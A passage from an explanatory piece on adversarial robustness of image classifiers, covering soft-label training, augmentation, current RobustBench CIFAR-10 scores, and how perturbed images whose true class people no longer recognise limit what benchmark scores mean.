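Invalid training images are the hardest to repair. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing them, but their largest training run used 500 million examples, and the attack produces different pictures as the network changes. Checking each example for two seconds would take one person more than 30 years without a break. Only an automatic filter could do this, and it would have to remove pictures that no longer show a horse, for example, while keeping those that are hard to recognize but still do, because the network should learn from them.

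Softening the label avoids this all-or-nothing choice. In alternate training steps at large budgets, Addepalli and colleagues replace the target for an attacked picture with a mixture of two of the network's own outputs:

$$\alpha\,f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,f(x+\hat{\delta})$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean picture, and f(x + δ̂) is its output after a perturbation at least as large as the one being trained on. If the network gives a clean picture of a frog 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed version 20% for "frog" and 70% for "deer", then with α at 0.75 the target becomes about 73% frog and 21% deer. The network is therefore no longer trained to classify a deer-like picture as a frog with certainty.

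The method seems to help. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 58.04%, compared with 56.17% for an earlier method on the same architecture, and the two are almost equally accurate on clean images. The team also changed several other parts of training, so softer labels may account for only some of the gain. The method also uses the network's judgements in place of human ones, so where the two differ, training can reinforce the difference.

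Another partial remedy is to vary the training images in ways that people ignore. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the MNIST digits as well as perturbing them, the trained networks agreed with people more often about digits whose class had changed. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Reading the current scores

The top of the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench for perturbations of 8/255 now looks like this:

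| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Livermore) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Livermore) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the finished Livermore network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks it as the most robust of the 98 networks in this category, based on AutoAttack alone. It is second on the leaderboard because an attack adapted to the extra operation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. The newest entries date from 2024, so the table does not include the vision transformer for which Wu and colleagues reported 74.97%.

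A network that scores 73.71% gets more than a quarter of the test images wrong, but the attack doesn't cause all of these errors. The network misclassifies 6.3% of the images before the attack, about the same error rate as the students in Ho-Phuoc's experiment. People could not reliably match 7.3% of the test images to their labels after the attack, though these two groups may overlap. Still, by the average rater's standard, almost two-thirds of the network's errors are real errors, and CIFAR-10 remains unsolved.

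Doubtful labels make small differences between networks less meaningful than the decimals suggest. The top two entries are 61 images apart, and the fourth and fifth are 38 apart, but 727 of the first entry's failures have doubtful labels. Scoring each network against what people see in its own attacked images could change the order.

Relying on the original labels would become a more serious problem at much higher scores. If 7.3% of attacked images were invalid for a future network too, it could exceed 92.7% only by giving some images their original label, such as "horse", when people no longer see a horse in them. Further gains would make its answers less like a person's. Today's networks score far below that point, so they can still improve a lot in ways that people would recognise as improvements.
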